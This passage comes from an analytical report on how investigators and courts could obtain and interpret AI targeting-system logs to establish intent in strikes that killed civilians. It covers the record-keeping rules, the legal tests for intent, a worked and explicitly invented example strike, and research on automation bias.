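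This is partly because the assessments are meant to establish whether American forces "more likely than not" harmed civilians, and what the forces can learn from it. When commands share lessons from an investigation with the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, they must take care to leave out findings about individual accountability. That may encourage witnesses to speak frankly, but it makes the center a poor place to look for evidence of intent.

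Under the instruction, if credible information indicates that criminal activity caused the harm, staff must immediately stop the assessment, preserve the evidence and notify military criminal investigators. This is the strongest preservation duty in the American rules on civilian harm, but it applies only once somebody has recognised a possible crime. An approval that looks like an honest mistake may never trigger the duty, even though the log might be the only evidence that it was not one.

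Under the instruction, commands follow the department's general records rules on how long to keep their reports. Those rules implement the Federal Records Act, which requires agencies to document their decisions adequately and to destroy records only under approved schedules. A saved targeting log would almost certainly be a federal record, but it is less clear that the Act requires anyone to save a warning that appeared on a screen for a few seconds.

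### What the Pentagon cut in 2025

Much of the support for carrying out the instruction is gone. The Army was developing a data platform to standardise reports of civilian harm, which the department planned to start using on 1 October 2025, but the Army stopped funding it. The department's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) attributes the decision to a "realignment of priorities and resources". Over the same year, the center's staff fell from about 40 to nine.

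*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon scrapped a records database. The database had never entered service, so no archive was deleted, and it would have held summaries of incidents rather than targeting logs. The loss of staff may matter more for a criminal case. Officials told Turse that the center's remaining staff are prevented from investigating major incidents such as Minab.

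Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the administration ended the wider civilian-protection programme in 2025, but the duties still exist on paper. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, noted in May that federal law still requires both a civilian-casualty policy and the center. A year earlier, the department had asked Congress to repeal the requirement for the center. The department's annual report still lists Instruction 3000.17 among the guidance it maintained during the 2025 financial year.

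The Inspector General found that the department "may not comply" with its own policy and recommended a plan for complying with the law. The under secretary for policy disagreed that a plan was necessary, and the Joint Staff maintained that the department's components were still meeting their statutory duties. Some of the failures predate 2025. The committee running the programme took until December 2024 to settle which offices were responsible for which tasks.

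In July 2026 members of Congress warned that the administration might be breaking the law (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*). By August it seemed that the civilian-protection program might be partly restored (Rose and Allam, 2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*).

### Britain, NATO and the European Union

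The British Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI, in November 2024. It covers AI across the armed forces, including decision support, and puts senior officers in charge of assessing and managing the risks. The ministry can enforce the directive through its chain of command, but it is not an Act of Parliament.

In 2021, NATO allies agreed on principles for AI that include "explainability and traceability". Under that principle, AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods and procedures. The principles are a political commitment, and each ally decides how to carry them out. They don't specify which records an ally must keep after a strike.

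The European Union's AI Act sets detailed logging duties for civilian AI systems. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and users must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the logs must cover the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

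A prosecutor would want nearly the same list for the clinic, with a building in place of the face. But Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act may therefore require police to record who confirmed a match when they search for a suspect's face, but it places no such duty on the same country's army when it chooses a building to bomb.

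The word "exclusively" leaves some overlap between police and military software. A company that sells similar matching software to police forces and armies may already have built logging for its police customers. The army would then struggle to claim that logging was technically impossible, though it could still object that the logs were a security risk.

### Who can obtain them at home

Military investigators have the best access because they have security clearances and can question the analyst, and because commanders can order units to hand over files. But the investigators belong to the institution whose conduct is in question, and a commander often decides whether a case reaches them. Instruction 3000.17 bars units directly involved in an incident from conducting the assessment. This helps, but the commander or a delegate still approves the result.

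Legislatures can demand documents and hear classified evidence in private. In the United States, Congress also receives an annual report on civilian casualties, but such figures can be incomplete. The Pentagon acknowledged killing more than 150 civilians in 2025, but CBS News's *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the count left out deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Even a complete total would not help to prove what one analyst knew. For that, a committee would have to demand the file on a particular strike.

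The public gets less information. Instruction 3000.17 directs commands to publish reports on civilian harm at least quarterly, but they may withhold material to protect secrets, counter disinformation or avoid damaging a pending investigation. The last exception is reasonable during a criminal inquiry, but it also lets a command stay silent about the most serious cases until the inquiry ends. The Pentagon's findings on Minab remain unpublished. Relatives can't sue under the instruction, because it expressly creates no enforceable rights.

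In an American court-martial, Military Rule of Evidence 505 lets a judge replace classified documents with summaries or edited versions. If the government refuses to disclose something the defence needs, the judge can dismiss the charges. This gives an accused analyst leverage. If the analyst argues that the full log would prove the display was misleading, the government must either reveal how its targeting software works or risk losing the case.

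In a civil suit, by contrast, the government can withhold secret records from the people suing it. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in the crash of an American bomber asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it without requiring a judge to read it first. Relatives of the 22 people killed in the clinic would face the same state secrets privilege if they sued and asked for the targeting log, along with the other obstacles to suing a government over a wartime attack.

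### Who can obtain them abroad

United Nations commissions of inquiry can ask a state for records but cannot compel it to provide them. They usually have to build a case from witnesses, satellite images and fragments of the weapon instead. That evidence may prove that a building was obviously a clinic, but it is much weaker for showing what appeared on a screen in a distant headquarters.

The International Criminal Court has more power over its members, which must cooperate with its investigations. Under Article 93 of the Rome Statute, the Court can request official records, and a member may refuse to produce documents only on national-security grounds. Article 72 then requires the state and the Court to look for a compromise, such as a summary, an edited copy, a different source or a closed hearing. If that fails, the state must explain its refusal, unless the explanation would endanger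 security. If a state breaches its obligations, the judges can report it to the other members, or to the UN Security Council if the Council referred the situation, but they cannot send officers to seize the records.

Article 72 also lets the judges infer whether a fact exists when a state withholds evidence. A prosecutor might ask them to infer that the missing log shows the analyst opening the warning. The judges should be very reluctant to do so, because the state, not the analyst, withheld the log, and the analyst is entitled to the benefit of any reasonable doubt. The provision is more likely to help a defendant who says the missing file would support an acquittal.

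Even when a prosecutor obtains records, the conditions attached to them can halt the case. Article 54 allows the prosecutor to accept documents in confidence, solely as leads to other evidence. In 2008 the judges halted the case against Thomas Lubanga before trial because the prosecution had obtained material in confidence from the UN and other sources and could not show the defence the parts that might help it. The case resumed only after the providers relaxed their terms. A prosecution could face the same problem if an intelligence agency provided a targeting log in confidence.

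States outside the Court have no general duty to cooperate, and the Court can only invite them to help. It has asserted jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza because Palestine is a member, so its judges could try an Israeli officer for a strike planned with Lavender. But Israel is not a member, so they could not require it to hand over the system's logs. A 2002 American law bars American agencies and courts from most cooperation with the Court. In February 2025 President Trump also authorised sanctions on people who assist the Court's efforts to prosecute Americans or certain allied personnel, which might deter a witness who has a copy of the records.

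An ally may hold a copy too, because allied forces share intelligence and sometimes a headquarters. Under Article 73, a member that received a document in confidence from another state must ask that state's permission before giving it to the Court. If the other state is not a member and refuses, the Court will probably not get the document.

### Records held by contractors

Some of the evidence may belong to a company. The supplier of a decision-support system might hold test results, user complaints and a software update history, and might run the servers that store the armed force's own logs. The contract determines much of what the armed force can demand. If it doesn't mention logs, the company may delete them on its usual schedule, at least until someone warns it of an investigation.

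The White House memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to use contracts or other means to stop suppliers from disabling an AI system or materially modifying it without the government's knowledge and approval. The aim is to keep suppliers from interfering with military operations. The requirement might also produce useful evidence, since an approval process should create records of which version was running and when it changed. But the memorandum does not require suppliers to keep operational logs or give them to investigators.

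A domestic prosecutor can normally use a subpoena or a search warrant against a company, although classified material raises the same difficulties as in a court-martial. Foreign prosecutors usually need help from the country where the company or its data is located. If a supplier stored logs in a member state of the International Criminal Court, the Court could ask that state to obtain them, but the government whose forces carried out the strike would probably intervene on security grounds. Employees who handed over classified logs on their own initiative could be prosecuted in their own country.

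### The duties compared

"Blank" in the table means that the rule sets no specific requirement.

| Duty | What someone must record | For how long | Who may see it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions, Protocol I and customary law | Blank, although states must investigate | Blank | Blank | The state is responsible; a commander who fails to act may be liable |
| Federal Records Act (US) | Adequate documentation of an agency's decisions | As approved schedules provide | Officials; the public on request, except for secrets and other exempt material | Wilful and unlawful destruction is a crime; failure to create a record generally is not |
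| Directive 3000.09 (US, 2023 text) | Blank for individual strikes; the technology must be auditable | Blank | "Relevant personnel" | Blank |
| "Traceable" principle (US) | Methods, data sources and design documents | Blank | "Relevant personnel" | Blank |
| Instruction 3000.17 (US) | Basic facts of the operation and the results of any assessment | Left to general records rules | Military staff; the public in quarterly reports, with exceptions | Blank; victims have no enforceable rights |
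| JSP 936 (UK) | How the ministry assessed and managed an AI system's risks | Left to general records rules | Ministry staff; the public on request, with exemptions for defence | Internal measures |
| NATO principles | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| EU AI Act, with military systems excluded | Automatic logs of events in high-risk systems | At least six months | Providers, users and regulators | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
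| Rome Statute, for member states | Blank; members must provide existing records on request | Blank | The Court and the parties, subject to security protections | A report to the other members or the Security Council; prison for intentionally destroying evidence |

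## Reconstructing the decision from system records

Investigators usually start with the damage, because the attacker's files can take years to obtain. In the example strike, they would have a ruined clinic, 22 dead and perhaps missile fragments. This evidence is enough to open a case but proves little about what the analyst or commander believed.

### Why damage seldom proves intent

The crimes of attacking civilians and civilian objects lie in directing the attack, so a court must judge the decision by what the attacker knew at the time. In *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, Corn (2024) objects to "effects-based condemnations", which infer a war crime from the destruction alone. Pictures of rubble don't show why the commander attacked, what the commander thought the enemy was doing there, or what other options were available.

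Corn, a former US Army lawyer, distinguishes two burdens on the prosecution. It must first produce enough evidence that a rational court could convict, and civilian deaths may meet this burden. It must then persuade the court beyond reasonable doubt, which damage alone seldom does. Corn accepts that damage alone can do so when an attack kills civilians in an area with no sign of military value and nothing suggests a genuine mistake. The clinic strike does not meet the last condition, because the system had recommended the clinic as a military target, and that recommendation is evidence of a mistake.

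Ante Gotovina's case shows that a prosecution can fare badly when it depends on the effects of an attack. Gotovina was a Croatian general whose forces shelled four towns, including Knin, in August 1995. The trial judges relied heavily on where the shells had landed. They treated impacts within 200 metres of a military target as aimed at that target, and those further away as evidence of an indiscriminate attack. They sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison.

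The appeals chamber reversed all the convictions, with two judges dissenting. The judges found that no evidence supported the 200-metre limit (ICTY, 2012). One expert had estimated errors for a gun firing over 14.5 kilometres, but the guns aimed at Knin were 25 to 27 kilometres away. Another witness thought a first shot was acceptable if it landed within 400 metres. The trial judges had also applied the same limit to all four towns, although the firing distances differed by up to eight kilometres.

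Without the 200-metre rule, the majority found the remaining evidence ambiguous. Gotovina had ordered his troops to put the towns "under artillery fire", which sounds like an order to shell whole towns, but his artillery chief testified that the order meant the military targets already identified in the towns. Firing reports suggested that some units had aimed only in the general direction of a town. The reports were sometimes incomplete and in code, so the majority would not rely on them alone.

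The majority's reasoning has weaknesses too. Judge Agius asked in his dissent how artillery accurate enough to hit a moving police car could miss fixed targets by hundreds of metres (reproduced in Voudouri, *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*). *The ICTY Appeals Judgement in Prosecutor v Gotovina and Markač*, in the Cambridge International Law Journal, also faults the majority for discarding the impact analysis without reviewing the underlying evidence afresh. Corn, who uses the case as an example, had testified for the defence.

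Still, a prosecutor who tells a court, without supporting evidence, that 40 seconds is too short to review a target would repeat the mistake of the 200-metre rule. The court will want to know how long trained analysts take to review similar files on the same screen, and how long this analyst usually took. It will also need a witness who can explain the log's codes and abbreviations.

### Which records help, and with what

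Users of some targeting software take many actions that an investigator can look for. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, lets staff plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. It reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Such a system could leave the records below if its owner chose to keep them.

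| Record | Question it helps to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source data and their dates | Was the information wrong or old, and could a user have noticed? | Whether the user opened it |
| Model version | Had the user received training or warnings about this version? | Whether the user remembered them |
| Settings, such as the minimum score for a target | Did someone choose to accept weaker candidates? | Why they did so |
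| Query | Was the user searching an area, or seeking support for a target already chosen? | Requests made aloud |
| Output and score | What recommendation did the user receive? | What the user took the score to mean |
| Warnings displayed | Did the user have a chance to learn of the problem? | Whether the user read them |
| Alternatives offered | Did the user know that a further check or a safer option existed? | Whether there was time to use it |
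| Time on screen | Could the user have read the file? | Attention, and any earlier study of the building |
| Edits | Did the user engage with the details? | Whether somebody else asked for the change |
| Approvals | Who approved, and in what order? | Who was at the keyboard |
| Harm estimate | How many civilian deaths did the planners expect? | Whether the commander believed the estimate |
| Legal advice | Did a lawyer raise doubts, and on what facts? | Advice given by telephone |
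| Messages | What did people say they believed at the time? | Jokes, and conversations held elsewhere |

Messages are probably the most valuable records, because most of the others show only what people did or what they were shown. Edits are useful too, though easy to overlook. An analyst who redrew a building's outline before approving it had looked closely at the image, and will find it harder to claim not to have noticed a red cross on the roof.

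The row on alternatives matters when a prosecutor uses a failure to take precautions as evidence of what someone knew. Corn argues that what matters then is whether the decision-maker thought a precaution was feasible and left it out anyway. A newer photograph therefore proves very little about the analyst's state of mind if it was in an archive the analyst had never heard of, but much more if the analyst could have opened it with a button on the screen.

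Corn would also have prosecutors look beyond the strike to the commander's motives, the precautions taken in other operations, and how the commander handled earlier reports of violations. Logs could easily supply some of this evidence, since the analyst's previous approvals would be in the same database.

### A log of the example strike

The times and extra details below are invented, like the rest of the example. All the entries are from one night.

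| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 02:09:30 | The system scores the building at 87%, using an image 14 months old |
| 02:14:10 | The analyst's account opens the file; the screen displays the score, the image and a small warning that the image is old |
| 02:14:50 | The analyst's account approves the target |
| 02:22:05 | A planning tool rates expected civilian harm as "low" |
| 02:31:40 | The legal adviser's account clears a batch of 60 targets |
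| 02:38:00 | The commander's account opens the list of 60 |
| 02:41:00 | The commander's account approves all 60 |
| 03:20:00 | A missile hits the building |

Based on this log, an honest mistake by the analyst remains a reasonable explanation. The warning was on the screen for 40 seconds, but the analyst may have looked only at the score and the picture. The commander spent three minutes on 60 targets, an average of three seconds each. Nobody can weigh the evidence for a target in three seconds, so unless the commander had studied the files elsewhere, the commander relied on other people's work to approve them. The short review time is much better evidence that the commander reviewed little than that the commander saw a risk of hitting a clinic.

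Now add two entries between the opening of the file and the analyst's approval:

- 02:14:19: the analyst's account opens the warning, which reads "Image 14 months old. Use of building may have changed. Newer image available."
- 02:14:26: the analyst's account selects "Continue without newer image".

The first entry makes it hard for the analyst to deny knowing that the picture was old. Seven seconds is enough to read thirteen words, and those words link the picture's age to the risk that the building's use had changed. The second entry shows that the analyst declined a check available with one click. Together, the entries give a prosecutor most of what is needed to prove recklessness, but the prosecutor must also show that the analyst had no good reason to hurry. The rest of the log helps show this, because the commander did not open the list until more than 20 minutes later.

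The defence could reasonably argue that the analyst dismissed the warning out of habit, without thinking about this building, if the same warning appeared on 55 of the 60 files and the whole shift clicked through it. The prosecutor would then want the analyst's other files. If the analyst usually opened the newer image when the system offered one, the habit argument fails, though it would still be unclear why the analyst treated this file differently.

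Even the longer log would not prove a crime that requires near-certain knowledge, because an analyst who read "may have changed" could still have thought the building was probably military.

A failed check would be harder to interpret. Suppose the second entry recorded that the analyst tried to open the newer image but it did not load. The attempt suggests good faith, but the analyst then approved the strike knowing the check had failed.

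### Explaining the model and proving what the analyst saw

None of these inferences depends on knowing why the system scored the building at 87%, which may be impossible to find out. A learned model calculates its output from a great many numbers adjusted during training, and usually no single number corresponds to a rule such as "flat roofs mean weapons stores". Engineers can roughly estimate which parts of the image mattered by covering them and measuring how the score changes, but different methods can give different answers.

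Investigators can run the system again to test what it showed the analyst, but they need the same version of the model, the same data and the same settings. If the supplier has updated the model and kept no copy of the old one, they will be testing a different system. Even if the updated model gives a score of 41%, the analyst could still have seen 87% at the time.

Language models, which some systems use to summarise intelligence or answer questions, can also make a decision harder to reconstruct. They normally produce text by making a weighted random choice at each step, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Engineers can reduce this variation by fixing the random choices or always selecting the most likely word. Small differences may still remain, because computers round numbers and doing the same calculations in a different order can change the rounding.

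If investigators ask the language model after the strike why it recommended the building, its answer will be weak evidence of what caused the error. The model will probably generate a plausible explanation, but that explanation is a new output and need not describe the calculation that led to the recommendation.

An explanation that was on the screen before the approval can help show what the analyst believed, even if it was false or had nothing to do with the score. For example, reading that lorries unloaded at the building every night may have shaped the analyst's belief. Investigators therefore need the original text, since a regenerated version might leave the lorries out.

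Proving what the analyst saw is more ordinary. A log entry of "warning displayed" may mean only that the program sent the warning to the screen, where another window could have covered it. A screen recording is better evidence. Without one, technicians might install the old version of the display software and show the court how small the warning was. Neither method proves where the analyst was looking, but questioning and later messages might.

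The Yugoslavia tribunal admitted DNA results and satellite images that its judges had no means of reproducing. It judged the material by whether it was authentic, whether other evidence supported it and whether the defence could challenge it. A court can test a targeting log in much the same way. The AI model's inner workings matter more when the accused is a developer.

### Detecting later changes

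A prosecutor also has to show that nobody rewrote the log after the strike. One technique uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from data. Changing a single character of the data changes the code, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct a different text that produces the same code.

In a chained log, the computer calculates each hash from the new entry and the hash before it:

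hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, entry *n*)

Here H is the hash function. If an officer changes the 02:14:26 entry from "Continue without newer image" to "Newer image unavailable", the hash stored with that entry no longer matches its text. If the officer replaces that hash, the next entry's hash no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and quickly recalculate every hash, so the chain is useful only if an outsider holds a hash made before the change. The headquarters might send its latest hash to an inspector every hour. The inspector would learn nothing useful about the targets, but could use the 03:00 hash to detect any later change to the analyst's entries. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* mentions that decisions could be traced better with blockchain-based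 audit trails, in which several parties hold copies of a chained record. For a secret targeting system, an hourly message to an independent inspector would probably provide most of the benefit with less trouble.

Hashes cannot show that an entry was true when the computer wrote it. If the program recorded a warning as displayed while the monitor was switched off, the chain will preserve the false entry. Hashes also cannot show that the log was complete. If the designers never programmed the system to record dismissed warnings, there will be no 02:14:26 entry and no break in the chain where the entry should have been. Unless the outsider held a later hash, somebody could also cut off the end of the log undetected, because the shorter chain would still be valid.

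Hashing helps with a common weakness of evidence from armed forces. Wells (2025) explains in *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare* that soldiers often cannot document who collected an item, where, and who handled it afterwards, so judges may exclude it or give it little weight. For a digital log, matching hashes can show that the copy in court is the same as the one an investigator sealed, but not what happened to the log before the investigator sealed it.

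### How an accurate log can mislead

A log entry showing that an analyst's account approved the target does not prove that the analyst did. If the night shift shared one login, anyone on that shift could have entered the approval. Investigators would need duty rosters, door records or witnesses to work out who it was.

Weak control over accounts is a problem in military software. BNN Bloomberg (2025) quotes the complaint "we cannot see what users are doing" from an Army memo about an early version of NGC2, a network linking soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, one of the companies involved, said it had already dealt with the concerns and that the memo was out of date. In May 2026 the Department of War Inspector General (2026) found that the managers of a large data platform called Advana had no effective process for monitoring user access and no checks to ensure that data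 arriving from other systems were accurate and complete. Neither example concerns a targeting log, but a prosecutor should expect the defence to ask whether the targeting system had similar weaknesses.

Records can also make a batch approval look like a series of separate decisions. One click by the commander might generate 60 entries, each recording approval of one target. Investigators need to see the identical times on the other 59 entries to recognize that the commander approved the clinic as part of a batch.

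An average strike rate doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing a particular target. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel, with the help of Maven, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds or less. But many teams can work at once, and some of the work came earlier. A July 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) refers to preselected target lists. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing said AI targeting can outpace human checking. They may well be right, but proving that this happened with a particular target requires the recorded times for that target.

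Conscientious staff sometimes destroy evidence by correcting a record. After the strike, somebody changes the building's database entry to "clinic" so that nobody bombs it again. If the system keeps only the current value, an investigator who opens the file a month later will see "clinic" and may assume that the analyst saw it too before the strike. The system needs to preserve the old value and the time of the change.

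Hindsight can mislead investigators even when every record survives. They already know which building was the clinic, so they search for it and are likely to find some document that should have raised the alarm. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the Minab site years before the strike, but others missed the note, and the military's systems did not share information properly. Such a note proves that one person noticed the changes, but to use it against whoever approved the strike, a prosecutor must show that it reached them.

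Investigators could limit hindsight bias by mixing the screen the accused analyst saw for the clinic with screens for other targets, then giving the set to experienced analysts who don't know which strike went wrong. If nearly all of them approve the strike on the clinic, it becomes harder to call the mistake careless. The exercise would also show how long a normal review takes. The Gotovina trial lacked this kind of evidence for its 200-metre margin of error. The exercise could not show what the accused analyst had noticed.

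### Does AI leave more evidence than people do?

Just Security's article on AI and war-crimes investigations suggests that digital logs and regular audits of algorithms could help investigators reconstruct the moments before an attack. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (Vestner, 2025) argues that AI will make some of the less definite parts of targeting law more objective. If so, courts may have more measurable facts to examine, such as a harm estimate or a confidence score. Without such records, they may be left with evidence like the Gotovina firing reports, some of which were incomplete and in code.

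But people can leave excellent records. Wells recounts that Allied forces seized hundreds of tons of official German documents after the Second World War, which became the principal evidence at Nuremberg. German officials had recorded their crimes in great detail because they never expected to answer for them. In those files, officials also explained to each other what they were doing and why, which a log of clicks usually doesn't show.

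Paper records also survive unless somebody destroys them, whereas the contents of a screen disappear unless somebody has arranged to save them. A decision-support system with poor logging may therefore leave less evidence than a folder of photographs did.

The pace of the work also weakens the other main source of evidence, which is memory. An officer who spent a week preparing one attack can be questioned about it in detail, but an analyst who looked at the clinic for 40 seconds, among dozens of other buildings that night, may truthfully remember nothing. Investigators may then have no testimony to check the log against.

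Just Security points out that when software does part of the work, programmers and engineers may also make relevant decisions, long before an attack. Each might leave records, but in different organisations and about different things. Wells expects the new technologies to increase how much potential evidence armed forces collect, but also to make them less willing to share it and make it harder to use in court.

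Good logging improves the evidence of what happened and when, but it does not show why people approved a target unless they wrote down their reasons. A designer could require the analyst to type a reason before the "approve" button works, which might produce good evidence for a single target. An analyst with 60 targets to review in one night, however, would probably paste the same phrase, such as "meets criteria", into every entry.

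## Proving what the operator believed

At trial, the analyst in the example strike would probably say something simple: the computer picked out the building as a military target, and I believed it. This reliance defence has three premises:

1. The system identified the target as lawful.
2. The analyst believed it.
3. Someone with that belief does not intend to attack a clinic or the people in it.

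The analyst doesn't have to prove any of them. The defence succeeds if the court thinks the story could reasonably be true.

### Testing the defence

The system recommended the building as a military target, but whether it was lawful to attack also depended on proportionality and precautions. The screen also displayed a warning that the image was old. An analyst who relied on the score alone ignored part of the system's output and can't easily blame the system for that. The premise that the system identified the building as lawful to attack would be stronger if the display had shown a green tick and hidden the date of the image.

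Establishing whether the analyst believed the recommendation is harder, because people can act on advice without believing it. An analyst might approve a strike on a building because the commander is waiting, or because a lawyer will review it later, and have no opinion on what the building is. Proof of this would badly damage the analyst's credibility but might not be enough to convict, because the Rome Statute requires awareness, and someone with no opinion about a building isn't aware that it is a clinic.

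Whether an operator's mistaken belief excludes intent depends on the charge. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute it generally does, even if the belief was foolish. It is a weaker defence under the Yugoslavia tribunal's reading of "wilfully", which includes recklessness. An analyst who sincerely held the belief could still have been reckless, because most people who believe something know that they could be wrong.

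### When over-reliance is an honest mistake

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile system mistook a British military aircraft for an Iraqi missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The operators had about a minute to decide and could have overridden the system, but they trusted it, partly because they were poorly trained. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, asks whether the operators would have been guilty of a war crime if the aircraft had been civilian.

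Coco's answer depends on what the operators noticed. Coco considers automation bias together with complacency, a closely related problem in which people assume the machine is working and monitor it less carefully. Either can be conscious or unconscious. A psychologist's finding that an analyst over-relied on a system therefore doesn't settle the legal question, because a court still has to decide what the analyst was thinking.

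| What the analyst thought | Rome Statute | "Wilfully", as the Yugoslavia tribunal read it | Negligence offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's a weapons store", with no thought of error | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty if a reasonable analyst would have noticed the risk |
| "The system is sometimes wrong", but nothing about this building seemed odd | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Depends on which checks a reasonable analyst would have made |
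| "This could well be a clinic", and approved it without good reason | Probably not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| "This is probably a clinic, and I'd rather not find out" | Disputed | Guilty | Guilty |

The second row is the hardest. Coco reasons that recklessness would not cover operators who had no reason to doubt the machine, but could cover those who foresaw an error and had reasons to be more cautious. An analyst who knows that all such systems make mistakes has foreseen error in general, but may have had no reason to be more cautious about this building. If general knowledge were enough, nearly everyone who used a decision-support system would be reckless whenever it failed.

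Over-reliance can also help a planner charged with causing excessive harm. A planner who trusted the "low" rating in the example strike's log would not have made the value judgement that the charge seems to require.

Coco concludes that people who fail to correct a machine's error will be criminally responsible only where the law punishes negligence, or a form of recklessness that does not require awareness of the risk. This is right about an analyst whose trust in the machine removed every doubt, but it is too broad. On Coco's own account of recklessness, an analyst who over-relied on the system but still had a specific doubt about the building could be guilty under Protocol I.

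### Where wilful blindness fits

The analyst in the last row of the table is wilfully blind. The definition Coco quotes requires more than suspicion. The person must realise that the fact is highly probable and avoid confirming it so that they can deny knowing it.

This is difficult to prove. Even the log entry "Continue without newer image" would not show that the analyst thought the building was probably civilian. The prosecutor must also show why the analyst skipped the check. Someone who skips it to finish the shift on time is careless or reckless, but isn't trying to stay ignorant. A message such as "don't open the new one, we'll lose the target" would be very good evidence that the analyst was.

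Wilful blindness matters most at the International Criminal Court. Where recklessness is enough, the prosecutor doesn't need to prove wilful blindness, because the operator's suspicion already proves awareness of the risk. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, however, the prosecutor must prove something that counts as knowledge. The legal scholar Tim McFarland has proposed reading the article's definition of knowledge to include wilful blindness, but Coco found no decision of the Court adopting this reading.

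Coco adds that even if judges accepted wilful blindness as knowledge, they might still find that the analyst did not intend civilians to be the object of the attack. This seems too cautious. If an analyst knew that a building was a clinic and chose to attack it, few judges would doubt the intent. If the law treats a wilfully blind analyst as having the same knowledge, judges should reach the same conclusion. Those who resist it are probably uneasy about treating suspicion as knowledge at all, and Article 22's rule of strict construction gives them some support.

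The moral case for punishing wilful blindness is easier to make. Devitt (2022), writing on moral responsibility in teams of soldiers and AI systems, argues that badly informed people are blameworthy only if their own actions kept them from being informed. An analyst who avoids looking at the newer photograph meets that condition.

### What experiments say about over-reliance

A court will want to know whether a trained person could plausibly approve a strike on a clinic without noticing anything wrong. Much of the older research on how people use automated aids comes from aviation. In experiments that Coco reviews, people with a computer aid did better than people without one when the aid was right, and worse when it was wrong, even though they were free to ignore it. Pilots over-trusted automated systems, such as engine-fire detectors, even when they knew the systems could fail.

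Those results help the defence, because they show over-reliance among professionals. They also help the prosecutor a little, because the pilots knew about the risk of error and relied on the aids anyway. Some early studies found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their decisions, although researchers disagree about this. If the finding is right, people can partly control their attention, which makes it harder to argue that bias left the analyst no choice.

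In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds, each giving them seven or ten seconds to identify a partly or wholly obscured aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

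Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate rose from 20% for people with the least background in AI to a peak of 25% for those with a moderate background, then fell to 16% for those with the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make analysts more trusting without making them better at spotting errors, though the experiment did not test a course.

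When the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, participants changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an algorithm. They deferred more to the algorithm only when told that the adviser was still in training. An analyst who relied on a respected colleague might therefore make much the same mistake as one who relied on software.

The 23% figure does not measure bias, because some participants changed a wrong answer to a right one, and in other rounds the advice agreed with their answer and gave them no reason to change it. The model for AI advice also explained less than 2% of the variation in whether people changed their answers. An expert witness could use the study to say that over-reliance happens, but the study would be almost useless for working out whether this analyst over-relied on the system that night.

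Horowitz and Kahn defend using ordinary adults as participants by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. That is doubtful for an analyst who has done the work for months. Experience might reduce over-reliance, but Coco points out that military hierarchy and combat stress may increase it. Unlike the analyst, who saw the score as soon as the file opened, participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice.

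*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses a more relevant group. It compares future officers at the United States Military Academy with civilians of similar age and education on a hypothetical target-identification task, with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The comparison helps separate the effects of military selection and training from those of youth and schooling. But cadets are students, so the results apply better to a new lieutenant than to an experienced targeting analyst, and nobody dies if a participant chooses wrongly. According to the paper, behavioural research on automation bias in military settings is limited, so a witness who told a court how officers generally behave would be going beyond the evidence.

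These experiments mostly involve people who are trying to answer correctly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who could gain from giving a false answer. In their first study, 597 Americans privately observed ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by overreporting. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine report for them.

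| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Gave the machine an explicit rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. The researchers think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can avoid saying outright that they want it. The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the effect, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone who turned it at random would have looked dishonest six times out of seven.

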